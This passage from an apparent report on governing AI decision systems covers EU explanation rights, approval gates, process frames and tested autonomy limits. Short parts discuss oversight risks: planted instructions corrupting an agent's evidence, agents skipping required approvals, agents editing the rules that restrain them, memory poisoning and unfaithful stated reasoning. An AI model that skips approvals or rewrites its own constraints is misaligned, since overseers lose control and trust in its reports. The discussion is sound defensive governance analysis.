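### What European law makes a company explain

European data protection law focuses on the person a decision affects, whereas American law focuses on whether a professional can check the advice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention,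 express a view and contest the decision. A credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

People can't contest a decision very well if they don't know how a company reached it. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had scored her automatically and found her a poor risk. When she asked how it had scored her, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good, which seemed to contradict the refusal.

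An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what the company should disclose, including the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a year of scores from the same calculation to let her check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must explain to the person concerned, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must do this even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because most people couldn't use them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

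The words "actually applied" are the most demanding part of the ruling. If the real profiling produced a different result from the "equal weighting" the company described, the company has to explain the real profiling. A plausible account of how credit scores usually work wouldn't be enough. The law therefore requires a faithful explanation of an automated decision, which is easy to give for a points-based score and much harder for a language model.

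The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't decide this for itself. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access was therefore incompatible with EU law. The person affected may receive a short account of the grounds while a regulator sees the formula. This is reasonable because the regulator is more likely to have someone who can understand it.

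The ruling concerns automated decisions in the sense of Article 22. If an analyst at the bank really makes the decision, it is no longer solely automated, and the applicant may lose this right to an explanation and learn less than if the system had decided alone.

### The AI Act's duties, and their dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly closes this gap. Article 86 applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system", so it covers cases where a person makes the final choice. Someone who suffers significant harm from such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must provide this explanation, not the company that made the system.

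Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

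All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed two of them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (design for oversight) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I |
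| AI Act, Article 26 (competent overseers) | Deployer | The same two dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 (explanation to the person affected) | Deployer | 2 August 2026, with the difficulty described below |

The Annex III uses include credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not change the general starting date. Formally, people have therefore had the right to an explanation since August. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and without them it is unclear which systems Article 86 covers. The amended Act also exempts most systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly.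 A person who requests an explanation under Article 86 today may well not receive one.

### A design for the Brazilian armed forces

These laws set out duties but don't describe a system that would fulfil them. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues give a detailed design in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (September 2026). Their system of language-model agents would advise Brazil's navy, army and air force. They describe the work as conceptual and haven't built a prototype, so they have no results.

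A commander, analyst or staff officer sends a request to a coordinating agent, which splits it into smaller tasks for specialised agents. Each specialised agent can reach only the data and tools its role needs. The agents help with decisions such as choosing a supply route, keep a picture of the situation up to date, compare options for purchases and planning, and suggest countermeasures to a threat.

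For decision support, the proposal requires a justification that the officer can trace to the data sources the agent consulted. If the system rates an approaching aircraft as a serious threat, it must also give the officer the chain of evidence for that rating, such as radar detections, intercepted signals and intelligence reports. She can then reject the rating because one report is old, or because she knows of a friendly flight that isn't in the data.

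Any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems then reaches an approval gate, and it has no effect until a person authorises it. The system can't carry out an attack or other offensive action by itself. Braga and colleagues also vary what the agents may do with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | What the agents may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Query and combine non-sensitive data, and write reports | Staff; no automated action directly affects operational systems |
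| Strategic | Analyse consolidated intelligence and produce scenarios | General officers and the Ministry of Defence |
| Operational | Correlate command data and propose courses of action | The operational commander, who must approve |
| Tactical | Raise immediate alerts and make suggestions from live sensor data | A person, who directly controls any effect on weapons |

Most of this is A1 on the scale from A0 to A4, but the approval gate makes it A2 wherever the system has an action ready to run. The design also protects the grounds that the system shows. Every instruction must come from an authenticated source in the chain of command, the system logs it for later audit, and a monitor flags agents that drift from the task an officer gave them. Without these protections, an enemy who planted a false instruction in a document could corrupt both the recommendation and its justification, and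 the officer would see coherent evidence for the wrong conclusion.

Braga and colleagues suggest testing a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise. They would measure how much faster officers receive options, how closely the system's recommendations match those of experts, how well the system resists attack, and what share of its recommendations come with a complete chain of evidence. They would also record how often people override the system and how long they take to approve its recommendations.

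The last two measures are hard to interpret. The proposal counts them as costs of human oversight, which favors quick approvals even though an officer who approves in four seconds may have read nothing. Few overrides could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that nobody is checking them. A complete chain of evidence shows that each claim has a source, but not that the source supports the claim. A better exercise would include some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the officers stop. This would directly test the main claim of this view, which none of the proposed measures does.

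### What the analyst must see

The importer is a company, and the GDPR protects people. Its two local owners are people, so the bank does have duties about their data, but the importer itself probably has no right to an explanation under either European law. The AI Act's entry on credit concerns the creditworthiness of individuals, and judging whether a business is a front is a different task. The bank can still use these duties as a standard for its own software. Taken together, they suggest that the analyst should see the following before she decides:

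- **The recommendation and its alternatives.** The system recommends holding the application. She could also accept it, refuse it or ask for more papers.
- **Each fact, with its source and date.** She can open the register entry itself as well as the system's summary of it. Facts that the importer supplied carry a label, like MYCIN's "You said so".
- **What is missing.** Nobody has recorded who owns the holding company, and the system searched the sanctions lists for the two local owners only.
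- **The rule and the threshold.** The estimated risk is 6% and the bank holds applications above 4.8%. She can also see the reason for the rule, which would have helped MYCIN's users with tetracycline.
- **What would change the result.** If ownership papers named an owner with no sanctions match, the estimate would fall to 2% and the system would recommend acceptance.
- **Where the system is weak.** The developers had few past files with foreign owners, so the estimate for this importer is less reliable than usual.
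- **Her power to disagree.** She can overrule the recommendation with a written reason and without needing the system's permission.

The third item matters most for this importer because fluent grounds hid the missing sanctions search in the first section. A screen that listed completed searches from the step record would have shown that the search was missing. If the language model writes the list instead, the format may be tidier, but the list can still contain the same mistake.

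The analyst needs the full grounds to decide, but not the model's formula, which belongs with the risk department. She may have to give the importer a shorter account, because money-laundering law can forbid a bank from telling a customer about a suspicion.

### Time and skill to review

The obvious objection is that a right to review the grounds doesn't give anyone the time or skill to do it. Suppose the analyst has to decide 30 files in a seven-hour day, which gives her 14 minutes for each. Tracing a foreign holding company takes her 40 minutes. If six files need that, she spends four hours on them and has seven and a half minutes for each of the other 24. She can just about manage if she knows which six to pick. In practice she'll probably use the system's list of gaps to pick them, so her review will depend on the system she is reviewing.

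The law does little about this. Article 26 mentions competence, training, authority and support, but sets no minimum time for a review. In July 2026, the European Union's amending regulation weakened the AI Act's general duty on staff knowledge. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but needn't guarantee "any specific level" of it in anyone. Article 14's reference to staying aware of automation bias also adds little, because someone who knows about the bias can still approve the thirtieth file of the day without opening it.

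Supporters of the view can reply that this is an objection to understaffing. The bank should work out how long a proper review takes and set the number of files accordingly. If a decision leaves no time for review, the bank shouldn't call the system an adviser. The FDA takes this approach to software for time-critical decisions. As for skill, the bank can send files with foreign owners to analysts who know how to read foreign registers. Good grounds also save time. An analyst who sees "holding company: no sanctions search" can order the search in a few seconds, while one who sees only a score wouldn't know anything was missing.

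This is a fair reply, but it assumes that people catch the errors when they have the time and the grounds, which needs to be tested by experiment. Giving people that time is also expensive. If the bank allowed 40 minutes for every file, each analyst would decide ten a day instead of 30, and the bank would need three times as many analysts, although the usual reason for buying such a system is to need fewer.

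## The view that a written procedure should bind the system

Managers can't review every file their staff decide, so organisations write procedures. A bank's procedure sets out which register an analyst must check, who has to sign and when she must ask a superior. A colleague can then compare her file with the procedure without redoing her work. On the second view, the bank should treat its AI system the same way. The system may choose its own actions, but only within explicit obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Other people or ordinary software can check whether it complied, which takes far less time than a 40-minute review of every file.

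Calvanese and colleagues argue for this view in their manifesto of March 2026, which grew out of a research seminar in Germany. Its 18 authors include staff of IBM, SAP and Meta. They worry that language-model agents may break compliance rules, ignore social norms or make bad business decisions, and that such agents are hard to test and debug. Computer scientists have studied norms for software agents for decades, and the companies that sell language models publish guidelines for governing them, but neither effort connects well with how organisations manage everyday work. Business process management connects better, because it deals with how an organisation coordinates activities towards its goals, and companies already use it to direct people. It has so far mostly assigned agents to tasks inside a process, but Calvanese and colleagues want it to govern agents that make their own decisions.

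They offer no working system or experiment, and they call for empirical research to test their assumptions. A later section covers tests of agents that follow procedures.

### What must happen, and how

Calvanese and colleagues explain frames with the example of an agent that handles student assignments. The university requires it to reject any assignment submitted after the deadline. This rule belongs to a normative frame, which specifies what must, may and must not happen. An operational frame specifies the steps to take. For a late assignment, the agent has to retrieve the student's name and ID, record them in a database, and email the student about the rejection.

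The university could replace those three steps with one prohibition: the agent must not delete a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then send the email and update the database in either order. This is useful if the database is down, because an agent that had to follow the steps in order would get stuck before it reached the email.

However, the prohibition allows more than it appears to. An agent would comply if it kept every rejected assignment and never emailed anyone, or if it emailed the student but recorded nothing. If the university wants students to hear about rejections, it needs an obligation with a time limit, such as "inform the student within a day". Anyone who turns a list of steps into a few general rules has to check what else the new rules allow.

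Process models also typically describe the order of activities without the goals they serve. An agent instructed only to send an email has finished its job even if the email bounces. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) addresses this with models that explicitly represent each agent's goals and strategies.

### One decision-maker or several

Calvanese and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the simplest, a single decision-maker runs the process and the frame covers all of it. At the bank, one agent would fetch the register entries, write to the importer and prepare the account. If a decision went out before the register check, it would be clear that this agent had broken the rule.

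The bank could instead use several agents and give each its own frame. A search agent may read registers but not contact customers. A letter agent may write to customers but has no access to the account software, and an account agent may open an account once it has the necessary approvals. This improves security, because an attacker who takes over one agent gets only the information and tools that agent needs. But the process can still go wrong when all three agents obey their frames. If the search agent's frame covers only owners who are people, and the account agent's frame covers only approvals, no agent has to look up the importer's holding company.

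A shared frame can close that gap. The bank keeps its three agents but adds a rule for the whole process, such as "no account opens until somebody has looked up every owner". Several agents are then responsible for one rule, and each may see only part of what the others do. Their goals may also conflict. If the bank rewards an agent for opening accounts quickly, that agent gains nothing by waiting for a slow search. Calvanese and colleagues conclude that the organisation has to assign responsibility for such a rule to particular agents or groups of agents.

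Someone must also be able to impose the shared frame. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs from those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. The bank can bind its own three agents, but if the importer uses an agent to answer the bank's letters, the bank can't impose a frame on that agent without the importer's agreement.

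### A frame for the importer's application

The table gives a small frame for the invented bank. Nearly every rule has a part that ordinary software can enforce and a part that needs judgement.

| Rule | What software can enforce | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may accept or refuse an applicant until the file holds a register entry for it and for every company that owns part of it. | The decision form stays locked until each entry is on file and less than 30 days old. | Whether the entry belongs to the right company, and whether it shows who is behind the holding company. |
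| No account may open without a second approver. | The account software requires approvals from two different staff logins. | Whether the second approver has read the file. |
| The system may spend up to €40 per application on register extracts and translations. | The payment tool refuses any purchase that would take the total above €40. | Whether a document is worth buying. |
| The system must hand the application to a senior analyst if an owner is still unknown after two requests for papers, or if the expected payments make no sense for the business. | A counter triggers the handover after the second request goes unanswered. | Whether the papers really identify the owner, and whether the payments suit a furniture importer. |

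Within these rules, the system can decide which foreign register to search first, how to word its letters, and whether to buy a translation or ask the importer for one. The second approver is an approval gate, which keeps account opening at A2 on the scale from A0 to A4.

The bank can move more work from the right-hand column to the middle one by using cruder rules. Software can't decide whether payments "make no sense", but it can flag payments above three times the usual turnover for a furniture importer of that size. A front company that knows the limit will stay just below it, so the bank would probably want both the numerical rule and the analyst.

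The spending limit shows how the choice of arrangement affects a rule. Suppose the bank has 50 agents, each handling one application, and a budget of €2,000 a day for documents. A limit of €40 per agent guarantees that spending stays within the budget. The importer's foreign extract and its translation cost €60, so the payment tool blocks the purchase, even though most of the other agents are working on domestic firms and have spent €5 each. A shared limit would let the importer's agent use money the others don't need, but the payment tool would then have to track spending by all 50 agents. Calvanese and colleagues mention both options, a limit on the whole organisation and local limits derived from it.

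Rules can also conflict. If the bank's procedure requires a decision within ten working days and the foreign register takes 15 to reply, the system can't both decide on time and wait for the register entry. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (2026) handles such conflicts with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions. The planner looks for the way to continue that minimises the total penalty for broken rules and the time the process takes. This is sensible for missed deadlines, but the bank should make the register check a hard constraint that the planner can't trade off, and accept a late decision.

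Researchers in this field have long struggled to turn rules into running software. The 2024 literature review *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* found only one project, COMPAS, whose studies connected formal compliance rules to a language that process software can execute. Researchers have many ways to write rules precisely but much less experience enforcing them in a working business.

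### Why the system was allowed to act

The grounds in the previous section concerned the importer's owners, payments and missing papers. If a procedure binds the system, people will also ask about the bank's own choices. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same seminar as the manifesto, calls the answers "framed autonomy explanations". Its examples include why a process can bypass manual review, why an AI can act without a person in the loop, and why a case goes to a person only after three attempts.

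Suppose an auditor asks why the bank's system ordered a €30 register extract without approval. A good answer would cite the spending rule, the manager who approved that rule and the date of approval. Software can copy these details from the frame and its approval history, so the answer doesn't depend on a language model's account of its own behaviour. This is an advantage of the view. IMDA, a Singapore government agency whose framework this section describes below, warns that the reasoning an agent writes out as it works may not faithfully explain its actions.

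Citing a rule doesn't justify it, as MYCIN's unexplained warning about tetracycline showed. If the auditor asks why the system gives up after two requests for papers, pointing to the two-request rule doesn't answer the question. The bank needs to record a reason when it adopts the rule, for example that a third request hardly ever produced papers in past files. Fettke and colleagues include such questions about process design, and they note that people can supply some explanations before the system runs. The reason for a rule is a good one to supply early, since the manager who wrote the rule probably won't remember the reason two years later.

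Fettke and colleagues also show how an explanation of a particular decision can go wrong, apparently without meaning to. Their example agent scores companies that want to become suppliers. It gives price a weight of 30%, timeline and compliance 25% each, and reputation 20%. A fictional company called GreenBox Logistics gets 5 out of 10 for price, 4 for timeline, 3 for compliance and 4 for reputation:

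0.30 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 4.05

The score of 4.05 is below the threshold of 5, so the agent flags the application for escalation and correctly explains why. It adds that fixing compliance would raise the score to 6.3. But compliance has a weight of only 25%, so even raising it from 3 to a perfect 10 would add 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 points, for a total of 5.8. A reader can tell that the advice to the supplier is wrong only because the weights and scores are visible. A few lines of ordinary code would have calculated the figure correctly.

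Calvanese and colleagues want explanations to fit the frame, take account of the context and reflect which actions caused which. The last requirement is hard to meet because a step record may show that the bank's system read the foreign register and then recommended acceptance, without proving that the register entry affected the recommendation. They also warn that detailed explanations can leak sensitive information. If the bank told every applicant exactly which payments trigger a handover to a senior analyst, front companies could use that information to avoid review.

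### Approval checkpoints in Singapore

Singapore's government has turned similar ideas into advice for companies. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Companies needn't comply with the framework, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the legal publisher Conventus Law points out in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

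The framework has four parts: limiting risks before deployment, making people accountable, using technical controls, and equipping users to act responsibly. IMDA separates what an agent is permitted to do from how freely it decides what to do. An agent may plan its own work even if it can access only one database, or have to follow a script even if it can access many systems. For work that follows a process, IMDA recommends constraining the agent with a standard operating procedure, because more freedom makes its behaviour less predictable. It also advises against letting users give an agent more authority than they have themselves. At the bank, an analyst who can't open an account alone couldn't authorise an agent to open one for her.

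IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale, so it recommends approval at selected checkpoints, which are approval gates in the terms used here. It suggests four kinds of occasion for them:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in medicine or law.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently, making a payment or sending a message.
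- **Unusual behaviour**, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits that users set**, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

Opening the importer's account should clearly require approval. It is less clear how to apply the category of irreversible actions. A letter cannot be unsent, so a literal reading would require approval for every routine request for papers, and the bank would lose most of the benefit of letting its system write them. IMDA offers its categories as examples of what a checkpoint can cover, so the bank could reasonably require approval only for letters that refuse an applicant or reveal a suspicion.

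IMDA also advises companies to keep approval requests short and clear instead of handing over long logs. A yes or no is enough for access to a database, but when an agent proposes a plan, letting the person edit it may be more useful. Companies should train approvers to spot common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and audit whether their approvals work.

In May, IMDA released version 1.5, which incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends measuring how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Few rejections may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and very quick responses may indicate automation bias or fatigue. If no approver can be reached, IMDA suggests that the system refuse the action by default.

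The new version also distinguishes more sharply between rules that software enforces and instructions to a model. If an agent mustn't use a tool, the company should block the tool instead of telling the agent not to use it, and any sequence the agent must follow should be built into the software. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to describe in fixed rules, such as harmful content, which another model may detect better. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, applies the stricter approach to its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the limits.

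The IMDA case closest to the invented bank is Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC. Its agents read tax submissions, company reports and property documents, and draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and each has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft. People review the work after the system has assessed the financial documents and again before anyone relies on the memo. The agents can't approve a customer, so this is an A1 system with an extra human check partway through.

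Dayos, an automation company, decided which of its agent's actions need human approval by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the action. The agent resolves 60% of internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts, and people handle the remaining 10%. The question about realistic review is easy to forget, but requiring approval offers no protection if nobody has time to review the action.

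How long an approval lasts also matters. In Tencent's coding assistant, permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. The assistant can ask again if a later command fits an approved pattern but looks suspicious. A permanent approval amounts to the standing permission of A3, even if a person granted it by clicking "approve".

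These companies described their own systems, and none of the three cases includes a figure for how many mistakes the approvers caught. The cases show that businesses can build such gates, but not how well the gates work.

### What the procedure leaves out

No procedure covers every case. A foreign register may change its website, an owner may die halfway through an application, or the importer may turn out to be a charity. If the system can only follow the written steps, it will either stop or take a step that makes no sense for the case.

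Calvanese and colleagues answer that a normative frame needn't describe every step. It sets boundaries within which the agent works out the rest, and the agent may adapt its handling of a single case to unforeseen events as long as it stays within the current rules. *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (2026) states explicitly that whatever doesn't contradict the frame is allowed.

This makes agents flexible, but it also lets them do anything the rule-writer forgot to prohibit. The four rules in the table don't mention sanctions lists, so a system that skipped the sanctions search for the holding company, as the one in the first section did, would have followed all four.

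IMDA suggests the opposite default for new actions that no approval policy covers, which is to refuse them. The bank could sensibly combine the two, letting the system do anything not forbidden when it searches and drafts, but only what is listed when an action affects a customer. Neither default would have caught the missing search, because software can't refuse an omission. Only an obligation to search for every owner would have caught it, and somebody would have had to think of that obligation beforehand.

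Finding the rules is therefore a large part of the work. Calvanese and colleagues admit that business logic is often scattered across diagrams, scripts, written rules and unwritten habits. They suggest that language models could extract frames from documents, or that software could infer rules from records of well-behaved agents. Both methods would help with a first draft, but a draft based on documents would miss the unwritten habits, and somebody would have to decide which agents behaved well before using their records.

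### When people work around the rules

A second approver may approve a colleague's files unread because she trusts him, or lend him her login on a busy day. In both cases the record would show two approvals, and an auditor who compared it with the procedure would find nothing wrong. If the bank then inferred its frame from such records, it could accept four seconds as a normal time for a second approval.

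The manifesto does not answer this directly. It recognises that work depends on unwritten practices, but treats them mainly as knowledge that a company has to preserve when it moves to agents. Many workarounds do contain knowledge, because people avoid rules that are slow or pointless. The Government Technology Agency of Singapore, which builds the government's digital services, seems to have drawn this lesson from its first use of coding agents. According to IMDA, the agency removed some of the complicated set-up that its controls had required and let users run agents in isolated environments with fewer approvals. People may give each approval more attention when there are fewer of them, although the agency gives no figures on this.

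Agents can ignore procedures too. IMDA's list of risks includes an agent acting without the approval that company policy requires. Calvanese and colleagues ask how designers can make an agent use its frame, but leave the question open. They note that pay, perks and recognition can motivate people, so an agent would need some equivalent in what it optimises. But a large enough benefit from breaking the rules can outweigh a reward for following them. A software lock is therefore a safer way than an incentive to enforce the second approval and the register check.

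### An agent that changes its own frame

Calvanese and colleagues also want agents to improve with experience. This creates a problem for their proposal, because if an agent can rewrite the rules that restrain it, it can remove a restraint whenever it finds a reason to.

Calvanese and colleagues distinguish adaptation from evolution. Adaptation is a temporary change to one case, within the current process definition. If a foreign register's website is down, the bank's agent might get the same official extract by post. Evolution changes the process for later cases as well. If post works reliably for months, the agent might make it the normal method. They expect successful adaptations to become candidates for evolution, and so to enter the agent's frame.

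That is harmless for postal requests. But suppose the agent notices that a second request for ownership papers rarely changes the outcome, and drops it. Applications move faster and no complaints arrive, so the agent would count the change as a success. Complaints are a poor test here, because a front company whose account opened easily won't complain, and the bank may not discover it for years.

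The manifesto's answer is to have people govern changes. An agent should return control to a person when its confidence is too low, and it should justify a proposed change with an explanation or a simulation of the likely results, so that a person can decide whether to accept it. Calvanese and colleagues present these requirements as directions for research. Elsewhere they weaken them by wanting agents to learn over time which parts of the frame they might "deprioritize" without violating safety, governance or policy, although an agent that could judge this reliably would hardly need the frame.

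IMDA's version 1.5 is more practical. It allows a light review for minor changes, such as small edits to a prompt, but says that a change to an agent's autonomy may need a full review. The bank can support this by letting the agent read the frame and propose changes, while allowing only a named manager to edit it. The frame should also be stored outside the agent's memory, since Calvanese and colleagues warn that attackers can poison an agent's memories to make it behave unsafely.

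The manager still needs evidence before she approves a change. She could run past applications through the proposed rule, but those files include only the front companies the bank found. She could also add invented front companies that do send papers after a second request, which would show her what harm dropping that request might do.

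## The view that the system may act alone within tested limits

A manager who can test a new rule on past and invented applications can also test whether some files need a reviewer at all. On the third view, she should stop the reviews wherever tests show the system is reliable enough. Safety then comes from the tests and from limits on what the system handles, and the bank's analysts can spend their time on files like the importer's.

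Suppose the system would clear 1,000 applications from firms with simple domestic ownership, and 20 of these firms are fronts. A reviewer who checks all of them stops ten of the fronts but wrongly holds 20 of the 980 honest firms. She raises the number of errors from 20 to 30 but cuts the losses from 400 to 220, because clearing a front costs 20 and holding an honest firm costs 1. However, each review costs 0.5, which adds 500 and brings the total to 720. The bank would do better without her unless each review cost less than 0.18.

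The system should be compared with the person who would otherwise do the work, who may be busy, if there is anyone to do it at all. Doctronic, a company that renews prescriptions with AI, makes this argument in its proposal to Utah, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Doctronic adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, requiring a review may delay a patient's medicine without adding much scrutiny.

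Some advocates go much further. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a viewpoint article in the medical journal JAMA predicting that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors, or doctors and AI together, in the cognitive parts of medicine. The head of a health AI company and a technology investor helped write it. The evidence for such claims doesn't always compare AI with doctors working under normal conditions. Physicians Practice (2026) describes a test in which a Microsoft tool diagnosed 56 complex cases correctly about four times as often as doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A later section compares people, AI and the two together.

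*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system act alone on patients' cases that meet defined criteria and support a clinician on the rest. On this third view, the system doesn't need to be better than doctors in general, only good at the cases it handles alone and at recognising them.

### A scope of practice and a safety case

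In medicine, a scope of practice is the set of things a professional's licence allows her to do. Liu and Liu, who proposed the A0 to A4 scale, adapt the idea to software. Their automation scope of practice records what a system may do and under what operating conditions. For the bank's system, it might read:

- **Permitted action:** open a standard business account.
- **Applicants:** domestic firms whose owners are all people, with expected payments below €20,000 a month.
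- **Operating conditions:** the company register and sanctions lists are available and up to date, and a senior analyst is on duty to take referrals.
- **Excluded:** refusals, charities, and any firm with a company among its owners.

The importer is outside this scope because of its foreign holding company.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sets out a procedure for hospitals to decide which tasks belong in the scope. Staff divide a workflow into separate tasks and give each one a starting tier based on its clinical risk, its urgency, how easy its output is to verify and how much it depends on a doctor's judgement. They then check for reasons to review the task more strictly, such as irreversible harm or conflicting evidence. Finally, they decide who may act on the output and who must supervise. High-stakes judgements that are hard to verify stay with a doctor.

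Liu and Liu's other instrument, the autonomy safety case, links the authority in that document to evidence from the deployment and to the risks that remain. Safety cases are common in other fields. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a defined environment. Writing the argument down exposes assumptions that people would otherwise leave unstated.

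In its case, the bank might argue that the system clears acceptably few front companies among domestic firms, and cite a test on past and invented applications. It would list undiscovered kinds of front company as a remaining risk and explain why it accepts that risk. Evidence from another bank wouldn't be enough, because that bank has different customers, registers and staff.

The scope alone only lists permissions. If an auditor also has the safety case, they can check which test supports a particular permission and withdraw the permission if no test does. Liu and Liu don't claim to have shown that the systems they classify are reliable or that delegated action is safe.

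### How the system loses its authority

Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that support it fail. The three responses suit different failures. The bank would withhold authority to open accounts for charities if it had never tested the system on them. If the vendor updated the model, the bank could downgrade account opening from A3 to A2, so that an analyst approves each account until the bank has repeated the tests. If the sanctions database went offline, the bank should suspend account opening altogether, because an analyst couldn't do the missing search either.

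The system's authority can become inappropriate even if its software doesn't change. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* makes this point about agents that look after a patient over a long period, whose condition can move outside the circumstances in which a doctor delegated the work. The paper recommends that the safety case state when an agent's authority shrinks or ends and what it takes to restore it. It also recommends named reviewers with response times, and a record that survives updates and handovers. The equivalent at the bank is a simple domestic firm that sells a third of its shares to a foreign company a month after its account opens.

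A good test record may still not be enough. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, argue that competence is necessary but that the chance of recovering from a failure should limit the authority a system receives. Their argument concerns AI that moves things in the physical world, such as equipment that repositions a patient. They assess recoverability by whether someone can detect the failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat its effects, and by whether the harm has a limit. If an action fails these criteria, the hospital should restrict, redesign or refuse to authorise it.

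These criteria also apply to the bank, which can easily freeze a wrongly opened account but would find it hard to recover money sent abroad. Capping outgoing payments at €5,000 for the first 90 days would limit the loss from each mistake and give staff time to notice it. That might justify giving the system more autonomy even if the model didn't improve.

Under the American Medical Association's October framework, as quoted by Kallur, authority should likewise be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Maintaining authority is the harder requirement, because once nobody reviews the cases a system handles, the bank stops finding out how well the system performs. The bank therefore has to keep checking a sample of cases.

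### Eye screening and normal chest X-rays

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, is a clear example of a system acting alone within tested limits. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye and gives a result without a specialist interpreting them. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to screen again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the system gives no result. It is intended for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It is not intended for pregnant patients, in whom the disease can progress quickly, or for people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, who need a specialist anyway.

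*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites and had analysable results for 819. The system detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 patients at a clinic had more than mild disease, the system would miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 other people unnecessarily.

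Thirteen missed patients is a lot if each would otherwise have seen a good eye specialist, but far fewer than the 100 the clinic would miss if none of them saw one. The trial shows how well the system detects disease, but the case for autonomy also depends on how many people would otherwise go unscreened. The system's future also depends on how it is paid for. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), American officials proposed in July 2026 to move retinal imaging AI, among other software, to a new Medicare payment track in 2027.

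Automated reporting of chest X-rays has a stricter limit. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit and certified in Europe in 2022, reports only X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. It withheld an automatic report for 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%. The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, though they may have left out minor findings on purpose.

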